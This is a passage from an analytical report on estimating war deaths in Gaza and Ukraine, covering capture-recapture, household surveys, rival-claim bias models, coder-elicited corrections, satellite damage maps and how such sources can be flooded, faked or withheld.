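Israel rejected many of the ministry's figures during the war, but by April 2025 it had not officially challenged any name on the ministry's list, although it was better placed than anyone to do so. In January 2026, a senior Israeli military official told reporters that the army believed about 70,000 Gazans had died, close to the ministry's 71,667 (Fabian, *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas*). This was not a formal admission, as an army spokesperson then said that the published details "do not reflect official IDF data" (ABC57, *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*). Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues (2025) also report in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* that recent studies found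 no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

The register does not show who caused each death. The Jerusalem Post reports that the ministry attributes them all to Israel, but that the Israeli army says about 13 percent of Hamas's rockets misfired in the early months and killed many Palestinians, and that Hamas executed others. Those deaths may be on the list. The public list also gives no date or place of death, so an outsider could not use it alone to apply a ten-death rule to one targeting system.

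### Capture-recapture

A register cannot reveal how many deaths it omits, but a second list of the dead can help. Suppose a hospital list has 300 names, a list compiled from online obituaries has 200, and 60 names are on both. The hospital list then includes 60 of the 200 people with obituaries, or 30 percent. If those 200 are typical of all the dead, the hospital list also includes 30 percent of all the dead, and the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. The general formula is

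estimated deaths = names on first list × names on second list ÷ names on both

The two lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different people, which leaves an estimated 560 whom neither list includes.

This estimate depends on the two lists being *independent*, meaning that being on one doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Families in a city with working hospitals may also have working phones, so their relatives may be more likely to appear on both lists. If this raises the number of shared names from 60 to 100, the formula gives 300 × 200 ÷ 100 = 600 deaths instead of 1,000, even though the same number of people have died.

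The estimate can also be too high. If relatives mostly report deaths that hospitals missed, the lists will share few names. With 40 shared names, the estimate rises to 1,500.

The method needs three other things to be true:

- Both lists cover the same kind of death in the same place and period.
- The researchers match names correctly. If they miss 10 of the 60 true matches because of different spellings, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.
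- Everyone listed is really dead. If 30 of the 300 names on the hospital list are mistakes and none of them is in the obituaries, the correct estimate is 270 × 200 ÷ 60 = 900.

With a third list, statisticians can test whether the first two are independent. Suppose the third list has 100 names, of which 40 are also on the hospital list and 30 are in the obituaries. If those two lists were unrelated, about 12 of the 100 people would be on both, because 40 percent of 30 is 12. If 20 are on both, the hospital list and the obituaries tend to include the same people, and the simple formula will underestimate the total. Statisticians correct for this with *log-linear models*, which can include a term for the link between any two lists.

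The correction has limits. Three lists divide the recorded dead into seven groups, such as people on the first list only or on all three, and the model estimates the size of an eighth group, the people on none. Different models may fit the seven groups about equally well but give different estimates for the eighth. Wesson, Jewell and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong model can give incorrect and even implausible totals. No model can account for people who had almost no chance of being on any list. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which used this method to count dead protesters, says all of its lists may have missed small towns and remote regions.

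### The 2025 capture-recapture estimate

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025), mostly at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), applied the method to Gaza. They used the ministry's hospital list, its online reports from relatives, and obituaries collected from social media. They estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries by June 30, 2024, compared with an official count of 37,877 (LSHTM, *Gaza: 64,000 deaths due to violence*). The 95 percent interval was 55,298 to 78,525.

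The obituaries were the only source from outside the ministry. They covered 3,190 people, of whom 1,721 (54 percent) were also on the ministry's lists, according to a passage quoted by Airwars. That share roughly measures how much of the death toll the ministry had recorded by name. Dividing the official total of 37,877 by 0.54 would overestimate the death toll, because the official total also included bodies without names.

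The two ministry lists are the most doubtful part of the analysis. Relatives had less reason to fill in the online form if a hospital had already recorded the death. Fewer names would then appear on both lists, which would raise the estimate unless the model corrected for it. The lists also dated from before the ministry removed the most names, so they probably included some people who were alive or had died of natural causes.

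The intervals from several plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Spagat, who had no part in the study, told the NZ Herald that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested, but that it had persuaded him the official count was too low. Both judgements are reasonable. Even the lowest figure is 25 percent above the official count, so the evidence for an undercount is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

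### The Gaza Mortality Survey

A household survey does not need a list of the dead. Its interviewers ask a sample of families who has died, and statisticians scale up the answers to the whole population. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, report the first such survey of the whole territory. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research carried out the interviews between December 30, 2024 and January 5, 2025, in four steps:

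1. The researchers chose 200 sampling points in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two areas that interviewers could enter. Of these, 70 were in ordinary residential areas, 41 in shelters such as schools and 89 in tent camps.
2. Interviewers visited ten households at each point, starting from a random one and continuing at fixed intervals. In shelters and camps they interviewed only families from the three areas they could not enter: northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah.
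3. One person aged 16 or over in each household listed everyone who had lived there on October 6, 2023, along with any babies born since. The interviewer then asked what had happened to each of them.
4. The researchers gave each person in the sample a weight, so that the sample matched Gaza's pre-war population by age, sex, home area and household size.

Only 58 of the 2,058 households approached refused to take part. The other 2,000 had 9,729 members before the war and reported 393 violent deaths. Weighting these responses gave an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had counted 49,090.

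Spagat and colleagues also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. About 7,700 people would have been expected to die in that time without a war, which leaves roughly 8,500 excess deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500). This is far below an earlier projection by Khatib and colleagues that non-violent deaths might reach four times the violent ones, and incompatible with a claim by doctors who had worked in Gaza that more than 62,000 people had starved to death by October 2024. But the survey took place before the famine declared in Gaza City in August 2025, so its ratio of violent to non-violent deaths does not apply to later in the war.

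Some of the survey's gaps would make its estimate too low. It couldn't include households in which everyone had died, because no one was left to interview. Interviewers also couldn't enter areas where about a fifth of Gaza's pre-war population remained. If death rates were higher there, the estimate could rise by 7 to 27 percent. The researchers also treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

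### Objections to the survey

The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin argue that the sample did not represent Gaza. In a 2026 letter to the journal, summarised in AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they point out that one team of interviewers recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths while visiting a small fraction of the households. They also used the teams' GPS positions to argue that interviewers covered only small parts of their assigned areas. According to Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, they concluded that teams mostly visited homes along main roads and skipped almost all side streets.

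Spagat and colleagues had reported the unusual team themselves. It recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and they found that it had worked in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Some clustering will occur by chance if the sampling points are random. If interviewers departed from the plan, as the GPS data may show, chance is a weaker explanation. But the researchers also recalculated the total without this team's data and got 64,100 violent deaths, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100 that lies entirely above the ministry's count.

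The objection about side streets mainly concerns the 70 points in residential areas, about a third of the sample. It is also unclear whether any resulting bias would make the estimate too high or too low, since that depends on whether households near main roads lost more people than others.

DellaPergola and Zlochin also worry about double counting, because many families split up during the war. Spagat answered an earlier version of this objection in 2025, arguing that Gaza has about 400,000 households, so the survey was very unlikely to include both halves of a family and count its dead twice. That is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a family that has split in two is twice as likely to be sampled at all. If 100 of 1,000 households have lost someone, and half of those 100 split in two while the others stay together, 150 of the resulting 1,050 households will report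 a death. The share rises from 10 to 14 percent without any more deaths. There is no such bias if bereaved and other families split equally often, which the researchers could test by asking each respondent where the surviving members of the household now live.

Surveys can fail badly, as they did in the Iraq war. Les Roberts and colleagues (2004) estimated 98,000 excess deaths in the first 18 months (interval 8,000 to 194,000). Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (2006) then estimated about 601,000 violent deaths by mid-2006 (interval 426,000 to 794,000). The Iraq Family Health Survey (2008), by Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths for almost the same period (interval 104,000 to 223,000).

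The last two intervals do not overlap, so chance in selecting households cannot plausibly explain the difference. At least one of the surveys must have had a serious error in how it chose or questioned people, which confidence intervals do not account for. Critics, including Spagat, accused Burnham's team of favouring houses near main streets, where bombs were more common. DellaPergola and Zlochin now make a similar objection to Spagat's own survey. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey's methods. The larger survey had problems too, since its interviewers could not safely visit about a tenth of their areas.

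The Gaza survey's estimate is better supported than that of Burnham's team. Burnham's team recorded about 300 violent deaths, each representing some 2,000 deaths across Iraq, while each violent death in the Gaza sample represents about 190. A few mistaken reports would therefore distort the Gaza estimate much less. Spagat and colleagues have also published their data, which allowed DellaPergola and Zlochin to examine them. The survey's estimate of the undercount, 35 percent, is close to the 41 percent that Jamaluddine and colleagues found by a different method.

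### Correcting the official count

An undercount of 35 percent puts the estimated toll 53 percent above the official one, not 35 percent. The ministry's count of 49,090 is 26,110 below the estimate of 75,200, and that gap is 35 percent of the estimate but 53 percent of the official count.

Press reports often confuse how far the official count falls below an estimate with how far the estimate exceeds the count. The journal's own press release about the 2025 study, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, calls 64,260 deaths "41% higher" than the official 37,877, when it is 70 percent higher. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025) has both versions, and Middle East Eye described the 2026 estimate as a third higher than the official figure. A monitor programmed to add 35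 percent to the ministry's count would report about 66,000 deaths instead of 75,000.

The correct calculation divides the official count by the reporting fraction, here 0.65, but the result is reliable only for the period the survey covered. Airwars found that 75 percent of the victims it identified from the first three weeks of the war were on the ministry's list, compared with 54 percent in the study that ran to June 2024. These figures come from different searches, but they are consistent with what is known about the hospitals. A fixed correction would have been too large in October 2023 and too small when few hospitals were sending data.

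Late additions cause another error. If the ministry adds 5,000 earlier deaths to its total after approving reports from their families, those people were part of the missing 35 percent. Dividing the new total by 0.65 would count them as about 7,700 deaths, so some of the missing would be counted twice.

The estimates also came too late for a trigger that is meant to act during a campaign.

| Source | Deaths up to | Published | Delay |
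|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's daily total | Previous day | Daily | One day, or many months for deaths outside hospitals |
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | June 30, 2024 | January 9, 2025 | 6 months |
| Gaza Mortality Survey, early version | January 5, 2025 | By mid-July 2025 | About 6 months |
| Gaza Mortality Survey, journal version | January 5, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | 13 months |

The interviews took a week, so much of this delay came from analysis and review. A survey team with its questionnaire and sampling plan ready could probably publish a first estimate within weeks. That would be useful for a rule used to review a military's conduct every few months, but not for one used to decide about the next day's strikes.

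### What share of the dead were civilians?

Neither the register nor the survey separates civilians from fighters. Both record age and sex, with similar results. Women, children and older people made up 54 percent of the dead in the ministry's data and 56 percent in the survey. These percentages don't measure the civilian share of deaths, because most men in Gaza are also civilians.

The age and sex data can still narrow the range for the number of fighters among the dead. The March 2025 list has 22,265 men and 8,304 women aged 18 to 59. If Gaza had equal numbers of men and women of that age before the war, all the women were civilians and all the fighters were men of that age, the number of fighters on the list depends on how much more likely civilian men were to die than women.

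| Civilian men's risk compared with women's | Civilian men killed | Fighters killed | Civilian share of all 50,021 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8,304 | 13,961 | 72% |
| 1.5 times | 12,456 | 9,809 | 80% |
| Twice | 16,608 | 5,657 | 89% |

Civilian men usually face more danger than women in war, partly because they go out to find food or dig for survivors and because soldiers may mistake them for fighters. Nobody has measured how much more danger they faced in Gaza, so these data alone cannot settle the question. Epstein similarly concludes that the ratio of civilians to fighters was neither extremely high nor extremely low.

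The best-known figure comes from Israeli military intelligence. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported on a classified database naming 47,653 people whom Israel considered active members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the military classed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. The ministry's toll was then 53,000, so the named fighters were 17 percent of the dead and everyone else 83 percent.

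This calculation counts everyone who was not identified by name as a fighter as a civilian. The reporters' sources said the true number of dead fighters was probably higher, because the database leaves out members whom nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. "At least 83 percent" is therefore too strong. If twice as many fighters died as the database lists, the civilian share would be 66 percent. The ministry's undercount, however, makes the civilian share look too low. If the true toll was 53 percent above the official one and the database included every dead fighter, the civilian share would be 89 percent. With both the higher toll and twice as many dead fighters, it would be 78 percent.

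The army confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first response to the reporters, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

Israel's public claims of militants killed are much higher but have been erratic. Officials implied more than 10,000 in November 2023, then reported 7,860 in December. The figure was 17,000 in August 2024 and 14,000 two months later. In January 2025 the army's outgoing chief of staff said 20,000, and later claims reached 22,000 and then about 25,000. Officials can correct a cumulative toll downward, but they should explain why. They have also put the ratio of civilians to militants killed at two to one, one to one, and two or three to one.

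Intelligence sources told the reporters that some of these claims came from an older database, which the army's Southern Command kept without names. The database relied on commanders' reports. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, though one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed. One intelligence source said that people in Gaza "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

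The figure of 20,000 militants is also hard to reconcile with the ages and sexes of the dead. If all of them were among the 22,265 men aged 18 to 59 on the March 2025 list, only 2,265 civilian men of that age had died, about a quarter of the number of women. The figure fits better with the survey, which estimated that 32,900 men aged 18 to 64 and 16,600 women had died, but it would still mean that fewer civilian men than women had died. The claim becomes possible if many of the missing, who are mostly men, were fighters buried in tunnels or under rubble. Epstein thinks the uncounted dead are disproportionately militants for similar reasons. If all 12,200 missing people were dead, the total would rise to about 87,400, and with 20,000 fighters among them, civilians would make up 77 percent of the deaths.

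The civilian share of deaths also changed during the war. Data from ACLED imply that about 15 of every 16 Palestinians killed by the Israeli military between March and September 2025 were civilians, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025).

A trigger that fired when more than half of the dead were civilians would have fired under nearly all of these figures, but not under the claim of one civilian per militant. With a 75 percent threshold, it would fire under the intelligence database but not under the army's public claims, and the army controls both sources.

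## Combining rival claims and satellite damage maps in Ukraine

Much of the evidence about the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 consists of casualty totals from the two opposing governments, rather than a register of names like the one researchers could test in Gaza. In September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died. In the same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510, more than nine times as high.

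A source that always reported half the true number would still be useful to anyone who knew this. But it is hard to learn how far off each source is when nobody has the true number. One research team tried to work this out from the claims themselves, and another asked the people who compile conflict data how wrong they thought their own figures were.

### A model of rival claims

In *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023) collected 4,609 claims about soldiers, civilians and equipment lost in the war. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 of the claims, Russian sources 247 and open-source investigators 169. The rest came from the UN, the US, the UK and various other sources.

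The model treats the true losses as a hidden number that each source multiplies by its own bias:

expected report = true losses × bias of the source

A bias of 1 means the source is accurate on average, 0.5 means it reports half the actual losses, and 2 means it reports twice as many. Bias here includes honest errors as well as lies. Each group of sources has a separate bias for each kind of loss on each side, so Russian sources can understate Russia's dead while overstating Ukraine's.

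The model estimates the hidden number as a curve of daily losses. It compares a daily claim with one point on the curve, and a running total with the sum of all the days so far. This distinction matters because 96.5 percent of the claims were running totals. The model adjusts separately for claims such as "at least 50". It also uses links between kinds of loss to fill gaps, since an army that loses many armoured vehicles in a week probably loses many soldiers that week too.

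The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, which describes what values are plausible before looking at the data, and updates it with the claims. The result is a range of values with a probability attached. The table gives some estimates for the first year of the war.

| Losses by February 23, 2023 | Claims | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian soldiers killed | 523 | 76,687 | 38,670–139,772 |
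| Ukrainian soldiers killed | 67 | 17,223 | 6,219–39,105 |
| Ukrainian civilians killed | 46 | 13,287 | 4,081–32,399 |
| Russian tanks | 501 | 3,380 | 1,704–6,178 |
| Ukrainian tanks | 33 | 2,051 | 385–5,946 |

According to the model, Russian sources reported 0.3 deaths for each Russian soldier who died (interval 0.1 to 0.5) and 4.3 for each Ukrainian soldier who died. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice as many Russian deaths as occurred, though the low end of the interval (1.0 to 3.4) is consistent with accurate reporting. Radford and colleagues found no evidence that Ukrainian sources misreported Ukraine's own military deaths.

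### What fixes the scale when no source is neutral?

Suppose that one source reports 6,000 deaths and another reports 54,000. The true number could be 18,000, if the first source reports a third of the deaths and the second triples them. A true number of 36,000 would fit equally well, if the first source reports a sixth of the deaths and the second reports 1.5 times the true number. From the claims alone, we can tell that the second source reports nine times as many deaths as the first, but not how many people died.

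The prior determines the estimate. Radford and colleagues assume that a source is unbiased unless the data suggest otherwise, and that it is as likely to overstate by a given factor as to understate by it. These assumptions favour 18,000, which would mean that each source is off by a factor of three. In this simplified case the estimate is the geometric mean of the claims, √(6,000 × 54,000) = 18,000.

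The estimate therefore depends on which sources are included. If a third source also reported 54,000, the estimate would rise to about 26,000, even if that source had copied the second. The researchers limit this problem by sorting the claims into seven groups and giving each group its own biases in the model. The thousands of Ukrainian claims mostly reduce the model's uncertainty about what Ukraine reports, and do much less to reduce its uncertainty about whether those reports are accurate.

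For military losses, it is defensible to assume that errors in the two governments' claims roughly cancel, because the governments have opposite reasons to mislead. Davies, a conflict-data researcher, told Fortune (2022) that Ukraine's high figures for Russian losses were probably meant to boost morale and that Russia was probably understating its losses. His team was also checking a Ukrainian website that showed Russian families images of dead and captured soldiers, because Ukraine had an interest in keeping the site accurate.

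The assumption is much less plausible for civilians in a besieged city, where every source may miss the same people. If all the sources record only half the deaths, the model will estimate only half the deaths, and the agreement between sources will make the result look more certain. One good outside measurement, such as a household survey like Gaza's, would help establish the scale of the deaths.

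Outside figures offer only a rough test of the model. According to Pentagon documents leaked in 2023 and described in U.S. Congress (2024) records, up to 17,500 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed, which is very close to the model's estimate. The documents' figure for Russians killed, up to 43,000, is far below the central estimate but inside the interval. However, Radford and colleagues cite reports that someone had altered the leaked numbers to minimise Russia's losses. US officials later estimated that about 70,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed, and according to the congressional records, Ukraine was reluctant to disclose its losses. Months of further fighting account for some of that increase, but the model may also have relied too heavily on Ukraine's figures for its own dead.

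The model's interval for civilian deaths also includes numbers that the UN had already ruled out. It starts at 4,081, but the UN had confirmed at least 8,000 civilian deaths by February 2023, according to Global Issues' *UN rights chief deplores Ukraine death toll one year after Russian invasion* (2023). A monitor could easily improve the interval by using a verified minimum as a floor.

The method gives good evidence that Russia lost more soldiers than Ukraine in the first year, because the interval for the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses, 1.6 to 14.5, lies entirely above 1. But it couldn't establish whether a trigger set at 10,000 civilian deaths had been met, because the toll could be 8,000 or 32,000. It also doesn't estimate how many people each strike killed, so it can't be used to apply a rule about one targeting system.

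### Asking the coders how wrong their figures are

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden records deaths in organised violence around the world, event by event, from news and other reports. For each event its staff, called coders, enter a low, a best and a high figure. The range between the low and high figures is not a margin of error, and in about half the records the low figure equals the best. The coders are cautious by design and often know of more deaths than they have evidence to enter.

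Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, turned the coders' knowledge into probabilities. They held a workshop with 15 coders, and 13 people then completed a survey individually. For each of 19 reported death counts, from 0 to 100,000, the survey asked how likely it was that the true number fell into each of several ranges. For a report of 13 deaths, one coder put 64 percent on exactly 13, 19 percent on 14 to 24, and 12 percent on 4 to 12.

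The researchers then looked for a curve that matched the answers. The best fit combined a spike at the reported number with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail towards higher numbers. They could then use it to calculate a distribution for any reported number, including those the survey left out. Their fitted equations give the averages below.

| Deaths in the UCDP record | Average of the corrected distribution |
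|---|---|
| 1 | About 2.2 |
| 10 | About 15 |
| 24 | About 23 |
| 32 | About 44 |
| 100 | About 131 |

The correction is usually upward and is proportionally largest for small events. Above about 23,000 deaths, it is slightly downward. The odd result for 24 comes from a coding rule. UCDP coders enter 24 when a news report says "dozens" and 3 when it says "many". They think that journalists who write "dozens" sometimes exaggerate.

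The size of an event changes the correction much more than the type of violence does. In countries with good information, coders were slightly more certain about fighting that involves a government than about attacks on civilians or clashes between armed groups, but where information was poor, they were slightly less certain.

A monitor must therefore correct the death count for each event before adding the counts together. The correction raises 100 recorded deaths to about 131 if they came from one event, but to about 218 if they came from 100 events with one death each. In the researchers' examples for 2020 to 2022, the corrected total for Syria was almost 60 percent above the UCDP count, because Syria's deaths came from many small events. In Ethiopia one event accounted for 75,340 deaths, and the corrected total stayed close to the original. But the Ethiopian total was much less certain,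 with a chance of about 10 percent that the count was at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

This approach suits a trigger for pausing a system better than a single number. Under the fitted equations, an event with 8 recorded deaths has slightly under a 50 percent chance of having killed ten or more people. A government could decide in advance whether to pause the system at a probability of 50 percent or only at 90 percent. It would still have to work out how many of the dead were civilians, since UCDP's figures for battles include fighters.

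The main weakness is that nobody checked the coders' beliefs against real deaths. Thirteen colleagues with the same training and weekly meetings may make the same mistakes. The totals may also be too precise, because the researchers draw a number for each event separately, so the errors partly cancel. Errors would not cancel if a phone blackout hid deaths in every event for a month. The correction also covers only reported events, so it adds no deaths for a village whose destruction never reached the news. The final version (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, still concludes that UCDP tends to undercount.

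### How the UN verifies deaths in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, part of OHCHR, instead publishes a verified minimum count without statistical correction. Each death needs its own record that meets OHCHR's usual standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". According to OHCHR's *Ukraine* (2022), staff interview relatives and witnesses and compare these accounts with photographs, videos, hospital data, forensic reports and court files.

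The mission verified at least 372 civilian deaths and 1,981 injuries in October 2026, according to its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). Almost 18,000 civilians have been killed and almost 58,000 injured since February 2022, according to the mission's announcement, reprinted in Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

First counts of civilian deaths are too low and are corrected slowly. In November 2025, UN News' *Ukrainian civilian casualties rise 27 per cent compared to last year* (2025) reported at least 148 deaths for October 2025. A year later, the UN monitoring mission's figure for that month was 183, an increase of 24 percent. A trigger set at 150 deaths a month would have fired on the later count but not on the first.

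These revisions also distort trends. The mission says casualties were 95 percent higher in October 2026 than in October 2025, but it compares a first count for 2026 with a revised count for 2025. The two first counts, 2,353 casualties in 2026 and 1,077 in 2025, give an increase of 118 percent, which is probably closer to the truth if they were about equally complete.

One drop in the figures does look real. Casualties in the Kherson region fell in October 2026, when a temporary local ceasefire covered part of the region. During the ceasefire, the mission recorded no casualties there from attacks but kept recording casualties from mines. Its contacts could evidently still report deaths, so lost contact probably doesn't explain the fall.

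### Why Mariupol is missing from the count

Russian forces besieged and bombarded the southern city of Mariupol in early 2022 and then occupied it. Matilda Bogner, then head of the UN mission, described an interview with a former prisoner of war who had been forced to collect bodies from its streets. He said Russian soldiers had to meet a quota of one truckload of corpses a day, and that meeting it was no problem.

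This testimony is strong evidence that many people died, but the mission could enter almost none of it as an individual record because it does not say who was on the truck, when and how they died, or which of them were soldiers. The relatives and neighbours who might know had fled, died or come under Russian control. In November 2022 OHCHR also listed Izium, Lysychansk, Popasna and Sievierodonetsk as places with many unconfirmed deaths. Ukrinform's *UN* reports that two years later the mission still thought its totals for Mariupol and three of the other cities were probably too low.

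Estimates that try to include Mariupol are much higher. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2023) cite Ukrainian sources who argued that more than 33,000 civilians could have died across the country by the spring of 2023, an estimate that is high largely because it includes uncounted deaths in the city. The claim may be too high, and Ukraine has a motive to make it, but the UN count does not disprove it because that count leaves out the deaths in dispute.

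In most months of 2022, the UN mission recorded more civilian injuries than deaths, usually two or three times as many. In March, however, it recorded 3,298 deaths and only 2,410 injuries. Executions may explain part of this, since they leave few wounded survivors, but thousands of injuries in besieged towns probably also went unrecorded.

The mission still has trouble getting access to occupied territory. Of the 372 deaths it verified for October 2026, only 12 were in occupied territory, where Russian authorities claimed at least 90 that month. Most civilian deaths should be in areas that Ukraine holds, because Russia attacks far more often there, but the mission says it could not check the vast majority of the Russian allegations.

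### Finding damaged buildings by radar

Satellites can observe places that investigators cannot enter. Radar satellites can do this at night and through cloud by sending microwaves to the ground and measuring the echo. A building's wall and the street beside it form a corner that reflects a strong echo back to the satellite. When the building collapses, the rubble scatters the signal in other directions, which changes the echo.

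A simple detection program compares many images from before an attack with several from after it. For each small patch of ground, it calculates

score = (average echo after − average echo before) ÷ normal variation in that difference

Suppose a building's echo averaged 10 units before the attack and 7 afterwards, and the difference normally varies by about 0.5. The score is −6, far outside the normal range, so the program marks the building as damaged. If the normal variation were 2 units, the score would be only −1.5 and the program would not mark the building. Snow, building work and parked lorries also change the echo. But a missile that enters through a window and burns out two floors may barely change the walls or the echo.

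Two numbers describe how well such a program works: *recall*, the share of damaged buildings it finds, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how much damage there is. Suppose a program finds 80 percent of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of intact ones.

| Place | Damaged | Intact | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
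| Front-line town | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| Large city far from the front | 2,000 | 98,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |

The program works equally well in both places, but in the city three out of four flags are wrong. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of damaged and intact buildings would report 94 percent precision, and a monitor that relied on this figure in the city would greatly overestimate how many flags are correct.

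A developer who knows the exact error rates can calculate the total number of damaged buildings. In the city, the program raises 6,500 flags. Subtracting 5 percent of all 100,000 buildings leaves 1,500, and dividing by 0.80 − 0.05 gives the correct answer of 2,000. But if the developer believed the false-flag rate was 4 percent, the same calculation would give about 3,300, and at 6 percent it would give about 700. An error of one percentage point, which a change of season could easily cause, makes the estimate almost useless. The program is more useful for choosing which streets a person should examine in sharper images.

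### Why damage does not give deaths

Estimating deaths from a damage map requires data on how many people were in the buildings when they were hit. Suppose two towns have identical damage maps, each showing 500 destroyed houses. Most people had left the first town, and its houses held an average of 0.2 people when hit. Nobody had left the second, and each house held 4. If 40 percent of the people in a destroyed house die, the first town loses 500 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 40 people and the second loses 500 × 4 × 0.4 = 800. Occupancy data can fail badly during bombing, as the Israeli phone method in Gaza showed.

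On November 2, 2026, several bombs hit the grounds of a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to receive aid. The bombs also struck an underground shelter. The UN mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) cites a Ukrainian figure of 72 dead and four missing. A damage map shows the attack as one site, so a program that assumed an average number of deaths for each damaged building would estimate very few deaths for one of the deadliest attacks of the war.

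Some weapons kill without damaging any building, and a radar map of collapsed buildings would miss those deaths. Short-range drones killed 68 of the 372 civilians whose deaths the UN verified for October 2026. *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes people near the front who felt hunted by these drones while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs.

Damage maps are still useful for checking other sources. If an official reports no strikes in a district where 300 buildings have collapsed since the last satellite pass, the official is wrong or lying.

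### Language models that read posts and news

A program that builds a casualty record from text has to find the relevant posts and articles, extract the place, date and number of dead from each, decide which ones describe the same event, and add up the deaths without counting any event twice. Language models make the first two steps fast and cheap in many languages. The sources on Ukraine show where the last two can go wrong.

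Similar numbers can measure different things. Scientists for Global Responsibility put the US general Mark Milley's figure of 40,000 civilian casualties near the Ukrainian claim of over 33,000. Milley's figure includes the injured and the Ukrainian one does not, so the two differ far more than they seem to. The UN's first count for October 2024 and its revised count for October 2025 are both 183 civilian deaths, so software that removed duplicates by matching the month's name and the death toll could delete one month's record.

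Circular reporting is the opposite problem. UN News summarised the UN mission's announcement of the 372 deaths, and Global Issues reprinted the summary, so a program that counted web pages would find three sources for one count. UCDP has a rule to prevent similar double counting when one report gives a total for a week and others describe single attacks. If the weekly total is 50 and the separate attacks account for 35, the coder enters only the remaining 15. Software can apply the same rule, but it needs data showing that the 35 deaths occurred in the week and area the total covers.

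Specialists get such details wrong too. Vesco and colleagues cite the study by Radford and colleagues as showing that Russia under-reports its deaths by 30 percent. The study found that Russian sources reported only about 30 percent of the deaths, an undercount of 70 percent. A program correcting a Russian figure of 6,000 would get about 8,600 using the misquoted finding and 20,000 using the actual one. A language model that looked up the original study would have a good chance of catching this error, which is a reason to make the software trace each figure to its source.

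Tests of extraction software usually compare its output with records that people have coded by hand. They measure whether the software codes reports as a trained person would, not whether the records are true. The 90 percent figure for Lavender had the same limit, since it measured agreement with Israeli intelligence. A program that matched UCDP's records perfectly would also follow UCDP's rule of recording "many" as 3. Two weeks after the bombing in Komyshuvakha, the UN had confirmed that "dozens" of the dead were civilians. UCDP's rule for "dozens" would make the software record 24, though the true number could be anywhere up to 72 or slightly more.

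### Flooding, faking and withholding

Governments and armed groups will learn which sources a monitor uses. Each source has different weak points.

| Source | Flood it | Fake it | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in a bias model | Create outlets that repeat one figure | Change how much a source exaggerates | Stop publishing losses |
| UN case records | Submit thousands of false reports | Forge documents or coach witnesses | Refuse access to sites and witnesses |
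| Radar damage maps | Demolish empty buildings to create false leads | Clear and rebuild before anyone looks closely | Jam the radar or delay the images |
| Posts and news | Repost old deaths as new ones | Generate images and witness accounts | Cut the internet and arrest people who post |

Flooding a system with claims works best when its software treats every page or account as independent. In the model by Radford and colleagues, another thousand claims from Ukraine's defence ministry would have changed little because they would all share the ministry's bias. A thousand false claims that passed as the work of open-source investigators could have done more harm, since that group had only 169 claims. The UN's method resists false numbers well because staff check each death, but a flood of false reports could take up the time they need to check real ones.

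A source skilled at faking figures would exploit the assumption that its bias stays the same. Suppose a government has always reported half of the civilians it kills, and the software has learned to double its figures. If the government starts reporting only a quarter, it will report 200 deaths as 50, and the software will double that to 100. Civilian deaths would appear to have halved that month, although they had not changed. If an independent source existed, comparing the figures with it every month would reveal the switch.

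Withholding figures is the easiest of the three and leaves nothing to disprove. Russia has published almost no official casualty figures since September 2022, Northeastern Global News reports. A model can then only keep using its old estimate of Russia's bias or rely more on claims from Russia's enemies.

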